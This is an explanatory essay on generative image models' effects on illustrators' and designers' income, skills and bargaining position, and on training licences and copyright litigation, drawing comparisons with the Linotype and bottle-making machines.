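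Two Japanese surveys asked about income. About 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers said AI had reduced their income in the past year, and 2.7% said they had lost more than half of it, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Those affected often said clients wanted faster work for lower fees, sometimes with AI tools. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reported that 22% of about 300 visual creators surveyed in spring 2026 had lost income to AI. The second figure may be higher because more people had lost income by then, or because the survey concentrated on visual work.

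An international survey of 1,500 illustrators, covered in The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), found that income growth was declining, which doesn't necessarily mean that incomes fell. In another survey, about 60% of illustrators said AI had affected their work or income. But ZURB's *The 21 who feel paid and what they have in common* warns that illustrators might be blaming AI for a year in which clients had less work to offer anyway. Tax records would be more reliable than these surveys, especially if they let researchers compare illustrators with, for example, wedding photographers.

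### How good buyers think the pictures are

Buyers of stock images rate AI pictures less favourably than the predicted sales would suggest. DJS Research's *Getty/Shutterstock Merger* (2026) reports a survey of 496 of the two companies' customers, which the British competition authority commissioned while examining the merger. Of these customers, 258 (52%) had used AI to create pictures or videos in the past year. Among those users, 62% thought the results were worse than stock, about 10% thought them better, and most of the rest saw no difference. The most common complaint by far was a lack of realism.

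Even so, about half of those who had made AI pictures used them in place of stock pictures. Presumably they found a somewhat worse picture good enough for an internal presentation or a social media post, which were among the main uses. Between one and three in ten used AI where they would not have used stock before, so some of the AI pictures did not replace any sale.

The survey probably understates how well AI can serve buyers. It included only people who had recently bought or downloaded from Getty or Shutterstock, so it excluded customers who had already left for AI. Respondents also compared their own attempts with professional pictures that had passed a review. The fieldwork ended in January 2026, so it missed most of a year's improvement in the models. However, only about one in 18 of the customers invited took part.

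In its final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), the CMA treated AI as a real and growing competitor to stock images. It relied partly on the companies' internal documents, which deserve some weight because staff wrote them to understand their own business. But Getty and Shutterstock also stood to gain if the CMA believed that AI would keep their prices down.

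Bookmarks on Pixiv reflect the judgments of many more people. In their first three months, AI illustrations received about 63 bookmarks a month, 16% fewer than the roughly 75 that other illustrations received. But Pixiv labels AI pictures, so viewers who disapprove of AI can pass over a picture they would otherwise have liked. The artists also differ, since many of the AI users were newcomers with no followers.

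A blind test removes the effect of labels by showing people pictures without saying how they were made. But if an organiser compares the best of 100 AI attempts with an ordinary commissioned illustration, the result depends on the organiser's skill at choosing as well as on the model. A fairer test would give an illustrator and an AI user the same brief and budget, let each choose one picture to submit, and have the client pick between them without knowing who made which. This would test whether a picture suits the client's needs, though the client could easily prefer one that closely copies someone else's.

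### Different from older pictures, similar to one another

The two versions of Goldberg and Lam's paper seem to contradict each other about variety. In the first, they reported that variety increased by 28% to 35%. In the second, Goldberg reported that AI pictures were heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which might limit their value.

The way the first version measured variety may explain this. A program turned each picture into a list of about a thousand numbers, so that similar pictures had similar lists. Goldberg and Lam then calculated how far each new picture lay from the average older picture for the same search term. They defined variety as the standard deviation of these distances.

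Suppose that a market has 300 pictures of rowing crews, half at a distance of 0.9 from the average and half at 1.1, so the standard deviation of the distances is 0.1. Somebody then uploads 100 copies of one AI picture, at a distance of 1.5. The standard deviation rises to about 0.23, so measured variety more than doubles, although buyers have only one new picture to choose from. AI pictures can therefore differ from everything made before and still closely resemble one another. In Goldberg and Lam's plots of a few markets, AI pictures clustered in areas that had contained no older pictures.

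The size of the increase is also uncertain. The paper's main table shows variety rising by 0.005 from an average of 0.081, or about 6%. That is far below the announced range, which came from a choice of several measures.

Artists who work without AI appear to be moving toward less common kinds of pictures. In Goldberg's 2026 results, they shifted into niches. On Pixiv, the 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI pictures and began to draw characters from a wider range of series. Some professionals interviewed for Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* check their ideas against a model's output and start again if the model produces the same idea. Such choices could keep human work varied even while the average picture becomes more predictable. They could also lead artists away from subjects they draw well and that viewers like.

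### Beginners and experienced artists

Image models help beginners most with execution. Someone who cannot draw a hand can now produce a passable one, while a trained illustrator mainly saves time. The gap between them should therefore narrow, as it has in customer support, where less experienced staff gained most, according to Chin and colleagues' review of earlier research.

On the art sites, beginners produced far more but remained less popular than established artists. About 11% of the artists in Lin's study took up AI. Those who had been on DeviantArt before DreamUp arrived then posted 55% to 60% more works. AI users who joined later also posted many works, but viewers downloaded their new works less often than those of the established artists. Lin points out that writing a good description and choosing the best result both take skill, and that some people sell their descriptions. Established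 artists also have followers, so the difference in downloads partly reflects reputation.

Experience gave freelancers less protection. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in the more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after the new models appeared in 2022, and that experienced freelancers suffered more than others. They may have had more work to lose, but the result also fits Siddiq and Zhang's finding that clients now give less weight to a freelancer's background and more to price.

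On the stock site, by contrast, the weaker artists seem to have left first. Buyers there choose a finished picture at a fixed price and usually know nothing about who made it, so a skilled photographer can still make the sale with a better picture. A freelancer has to persuade the client before the work exists, and an experienced one who charges more now has to explain why a cheaper person with an image model would not be good enough.

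## Where the comparison with image models holds and where it fails

Many designers know some of this history, at least from the Macintosh onwards, but they draw opposite conclusions from it about what image models will do to their work.

### Two readings of the same history

The hopeful view is that image models are one more tool. In *Generative AI won’t kill graphic design jobs* (Jones, 2023), Ashley Still, a senior vice president at Adobe, said new technology can "bring more people into the medium and increase the need for professionals". Her example was the camera, which did not end painting. *Creativity is human*, an essay by a design historian published by Adobe Design, claims that desktop publishing "created greater demand for designers and illustrators". *When AI-generated output is effortless, experience is your edge* (Adobe Design, 2026) makes the comparison more strongly: "Designers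 have been here before. Not sort of here. Exactly here." In *Ultra process* (Walters, 2025), Pum Lefebure, who runs the Washington studio Design Army, said, "I don't want to be the designer that's still working with typesetters".

Others think generative AI breaks the pattern. Eric Heiman, a San Francisco designer, told Walters that it was one thing to upend the way designers work and "another to eliminate the producer altogether". A cartoon by Stephen Collins shows Michelangelo finishing the Sistine Chapel ceiling in five minutes, while a cleric asks what is wrong with God's hand. Costantini takes a position in between in *What Are You Doing, Dave?*, an essay reviewed for the Italian designers' association. She writes that page-layout programs such as QuarkXPress and InDesign did not replace graphic designers, but that generative AI leaves much more room for doubt.

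Both sides have money at stake. When Adobe launched new image tools in 2023, it raised subscription prices by $2 to $7.50 a month and hoped to sell to more of each client's employees. It would also lose customers if designers left the trade, so it has a reason to reassure them. Studio heads save money when they can make a picture without hiring an animator or a 3D artist. Illustrators would gain from licence fees and from clients who insist on handmade work. Darrel Rees expects most clients to avoid AI pictures because they value originality, but his agency represents illustrators, so his business depends on clients doing this.

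Design firms grew after desktop publishing, as the historian on Adobe's site says, but prepress shops lost most of their jobs. Nobody has comparable figures for illustrators. Desktop publishing moved typesetters' work to designers, and image models may now do the same with illustrators' work, so designers can reasonably expect to gain and illustrators to lose.

### What the machine leaves to people

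Barnett found that even a fully developed machine almost never did all the work of a craft. As of late 2026, image models don't either, because someone still has to decide what a picture is for, reject the attempts that don't serve that purpose, check that the result is accurate and lawful, and take responsibility if it isn't.

How much other work remains depends on the job. Lefebure, working alone, made a hundred characters with AI for an optician's advertising campaign. For the Hong Kong Ballet, she used AI to work out the concept and then photographed real dancers, with about 150 people on set. Hey Studio in Barcelona used AI to try out ideas for a cheese shop, but used no AI pictures in the finished design. Joseph Bisat Marshall, who designs sets for film and theatre, says that extending a painted backdrop used to take a day or more and now takes five minutes. He adds that pictures are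 a step in his work, not the end product.

Some designers found image models hard to direct. Marc Català, a designer in Barcelona, spent hours trying and failing to generate a picture he already had in mind, and thought other methods would have been faster. Another studio could not get a model to draw a particular jewelled letter *E*, so it made the design in a 3D program. These interviews appeared in 2025, and newer models follow reference pictures much better, so some of the complaints are probably out of date.

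The tasks that image models leave to people mostly belong to the client and the art director. A compositor using a Linotype still did most of a compositor's job, but an illustrator whose client writes the description and chooses the result may have nothing left to do. In this respect, designers and art directors are about as well placed as they were after desktop publishing, and photographers who record real events are safe. Illustrators of generic subjects are closer to the position of the wood engravers.

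Buyers get pictures sooner and more cheaply, but they have to direct the work themselves. This can lower quality in ways they can't see on a screen. Costantini gives the example of a generated logo that looks fine on a monitor but can't be used for two-colour screen printing. A trained designer would probably notice the problem before paying the printer.

### Whether drawing skill still helps

According to Still, designers will always get better results from image models than other people because they know how to construct an idea. If so, illustrators could move to the new tool as compositors moved to the Linotype. Barnett thought a Linotype operator used everything a hand compositor knew, except where each letter lay in the case.

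Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested the claim with 50 professional artists, who had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, and 49 other people of similar education. Each participant looked at a picture and had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words for an image model. In four trials they tried to copy the picture, and in another four they tried to make something as different from it as possible, though the opening words of the prompt were fixed. The model produced four versions each time, and the participant picked one. A program then scored how similar the new pictures were to the original, with 1 meaning identical.

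The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Typical scores were between 0.8 and 0.9. The artists' copies scored about 0.03 higher than other people's, and their free pictures scored about 0.02 lower, where lower was better. Being an artist explained about 3% of the variation in scores for the copies and 1% for the free pictures. The artists were no better at choosing among the four versions, but these were too alike for the choice to matter much.

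Eisenmann and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, write descriptions for the same image model. Its copies were as close to the original as the artists', and in the free task its pictures were on average further from the original than those of either group. The best human attempts still beat it, and its pictures varied less than the artists'. This matters for illustrators because an image service can have a language model expand a customer's short request, which could give an untrained customer much of the benefit of an artist's vocabulary.

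The experiment could have underestimated the value of training, because participants were not allowed to draw, supply a sketch or retouch the result. It could also have overestimated that value, because the artists came from the researchers' own contacts and a picture can be very different from another without being good.

In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, 255 raters judged artists' own pictures the most creative. Non-artists' pictures came next, level with or slightly ahead of AI pictures based on human ideas, and AI pictures made with little human guidance came last. Human guidance clearly improved the AI pictures' ratings, but the comparison does not show whether an artist's guidance helps more than anyone else's.

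Results for design software are similar. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, gave 50 designers of apps and websites and 50 product managers three tasks, such as converting a screen to dark colours. Half of each group could use an AI tool that edits designs on request. Among participants who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Managers accounted for most of the saving, and designers saved time only on the hardest task. The researchers all work for Figma, which sells the tool, so the weak result for designers is more believable than the 20% figure. Participants also had to match a finished example, so the study did not test the judgement that designers are paid for.

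A much smaller test of AI photo editing, *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), found few clear differences between six professionals and six intermediate users, but groups this small could have revealed only large differences. *Artly* (2026), a paper about an AI tool that gives artists feedback, summarizes earlier research as showing that beginners often gain more from generative AI, while experts' skills still produce better results in many cases.

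So the old skill has some value, but that isn't enough to keep a job. Glass manufacturers decided that skilled blowers were not worth their price as operators of the Owens machine, and clients may decide the same about illustrators who use image models. Illustrators seem worse off than Linotype operators were, but better off than wood engravers. Buyers gain because they can do passable work without help. The weakest work should improve most in execution, while the best pictures will probably still come from people who could have made them by hand.

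### Four years instead of ten

Linotype production started slowly, according to Barnett's figures. The makers built 304 machines for North America and abroad in the first five years, from 1887 to 1891. By the end of 1903 they had built 8,618, half of them by the end of 1897.

Image models reached the public in 2022, and by January 2026 about half of the stock image customers in the British survey had used AI to make pictures or videos. In a 2026 survey that Stewart and colleagues cite, 91% of designers of digital products used AI tools every week, though this presumably includes chatbots.

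A factory had to build each Linotype, and a publisher had to buy it and find operators, whereas a new user of an image model needs only a web browser. Patents also slowed the spread of some machines Barnett studied, because patent owners could earn more by limiting the machines' use. The Owens company, for example, sold chosen manufacturers the right to make particular kinds of bottle. No company has such control over image models, because several compete and some models are free to download.

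The faster a change happens, the less of the adjustment can come from retirement. If a trade's members are spread evenly over a forty-year career, a quarter of them retire in ten years but only a tenth in four. A trade that stopped recruiting could therefore shrink by a quarter without anyone losing a job during a change as slow as the Linotype's, but only by a tenth during one as fast as that from image models. Barnett pointed out that trades seldom stop recruiting, so retirement protected workers less than this even during the slower change.

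The speed makes things somewhat worse for workers than before, though buyers get the savings earlier. The effect on quality depends partly on how fast teaching catches up. Oswin Tickler, a designer who also teaches, told Walters that universities did not yet have people who could teach AI from experience of using it.

### A union and a scattered workforce

When the Linotype arrived, the International Typographical Union controlled most of the larger newspaper offices in the United States. Barnett thought that some publishers probably accepted its terms because they feared a boycott, which works unusually well against newspapers. This helped the union reserve work on the machines for its members.

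Freelance illustrators negotiate alone, and a client who dislikes one illustrator's price can hire another anywhere in the world or use an image model. Dylan Kendle, a British designer, told Walters that AI was already removing paid hours from creative work and that designers needed a legal framework because they had no union. Few artists can afford to fight alone. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) puts visual artists' median income at £12,500 in 2024.

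They do have some collective strength. Gould credits lobbying by musicians, artists and publishers with helping to move the British government away from a copyright policy that favoured AI developers. Artists have also downloaded Glaze more than five million times and Nightshade more than two million times. These free programs alter picture files to disrupt training. They can protect new work, at least until developers find a way round them, but they cannot remove a picture from a model that has already learned from it. Some of Rees's clients ask for a guarantee that an illustration involves no AI. Such requests help illustrators more directly because they come with a fee.

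Even a very strong union could not save the typesetting trade at New York's newspapers, but its contracts secured lifetime jobs for the people already in it. Freelance illustrators who lose work now have no such protection, and no employer who must retrain them. Buyers keep more of the savings because nobody can demand a share as the New York printers did. The lack of a union could raise or lower quality. The printers' union kept trained people at the machines, but it also shut out others who might have done the work well.

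### Learning from the people they compete with

Image models need an enormous number of pictures, many of them made by artists who now compete with the models, whereas Mergenthaler did not need compositors' pages to build the Linotype. Type foundries that copied William Morris's letters and clip-art publishers that reprinted old wood engravings are partial precedents, although the copyright in most of those engravings had expired by then. Costantini adds that people who use free AI tools continue to supply material, because each picture they accept or reject gives the company a record of a designer's judgement that it can use.

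Stock agencies have found several ways to charge AI companies. Shutterstock has pursued deals with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Getty built its own image generator with Nvidia and trained it only on licensed pictures. In June 2026 Getty also agreed to let ChatGPT show its pictures in search results. OpenAI may not train on them, and anyone reproducing one must still buy a licence from Getty. Gould observes that this earns Getty money without improving a competitor's model.

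When an agency sells a whole library for training, it has to divide one fee among a great many contributors. The simplest method is to pay by the number of pictures:

payment = fee × contributors' share × (own pictures ÷ all pictures)

Suppose a developer pays an agency $20 million to train on 400 million pictures, and the agency passes on 30% to its photographers. That is 1.5 cents per picture, so a photographer with 2,000 pictures receives $30. A traditional agency might have paid $100 for one sale of one picture. The agency could instead divide the fee according to past sales, but then popular photographers would get more and everyone else even less.

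The income is also unreliable. Shutterstock's results imply that the division that includes training deals brought in about $16 million in the third quarter of 2026, down from more than $60 million a year earlier. And the payments reach only people who supply an agency. In surveys by DACS, a British society that collects copyright fees for artists, 96% of visual artists had not given permission for AI training, and nearly two-thirds did not know whether a developer had used their work. Gould suggests societies like DACS could sell developers a single licence covering all their members.

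Artists could force such deals if the courts decide that training requires permission. In the United States, this depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, based partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up ROSS had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the use was not fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the material for a very similar purpose.

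In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), published by a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan expects the court's reasoning to threaten generative models too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Illustrators can argue that image models also compete with the people whose work trained them. Developers can reply that ROSS was building a rival to one product, while an image model makes pictures for many purposes that no illustrator in the training data served. The main lawsuits over pictures are in California, where courts do not have to follow this ruling.

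Artists filed the best known of those lawsuits in January 2023, and the defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing is on 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the case began, and that there is no trial date. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, which has asked the court to narrow the case (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). A car photography company has also sued over at least 100,000 of its pictures (Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

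In Britain, Getty lost most of its case against Stability AI in November 2025. It had dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*). The judge found that the trained model did not store copies of Getty's pictures. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway, Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over early versions of the model that sometimes reproduced something like Getty's watermark. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

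Copyright is the only point on which illustrators could end up better placed than earlier workers, because artists own the copyright in their pictures, while compositors did not own their knowledge of spacing. A legal victory would bring artists money but would not remove the competition, because a model trained on licensed pictures would take the same commissions. Buyers would pay a little more and worry less about lawsuits. The Telegraph's creative director told Walters that the newspaper group did not allow Midjourney but welcomed agency models that came with protection against copyright claims. Licensing would do little directly for quality, though it might persuade some artists to publish work they now withhold.

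### Improvement that widens the task

Linotype operators grew faster over their first years at the machine, and later models had a wider range, but no model could lay out a page. Bottle machines did take on new kinds of work. Barnett describes how their makers gradually extended them from heavy, wide-mouthed ware to other forms between 1895 and 1917. The Owens machine also more than tripled its output in ten years. Many blowers failed to move into the branches that still worked by hand, and those who did move could lose their work again when the machines reached them.

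Image models have gained new abilities much faster. Comic artists lost much of their early protection within about three years. A glass manufacturer had to buy or convert a machine to get a new ability, whereas an update to an image service reaches every customer at once. Progress did not stop by 2026, although Walters reported that some experts expected it to because developers would run out of human-made material.

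Workers are therefore worse off than they were after the Linotype, since an illustrator who switches to a subject the models draw badly may have to switch again within a year or two. Beginners are also harder to advise. The historian on Adobe's site told an anxious design student with two years left to stay in school, as long as people value human creativity. Barnett thought the bottle-blowers' union should have changed its apprenticeship rules sooner, which would have kept a thousand or more men out of a shrinking craft. Staying in school is riskier for a future illustrator than for someone who will mostly direct and select images.

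Buyers benefit from each improvement without replacing any equipment. Quality also improves, as long as users can recognise what is still wrong. Costantini warns that a stronger tool gives people who cannot analyse a problem "more convincing errors, not better solutions". Dines, the designer behind Studio Blup in London, worries that people who spend two years writing descriptions will lose the skills they no longer practise, and if he is right, the first sign will be faults that nobody corrects.
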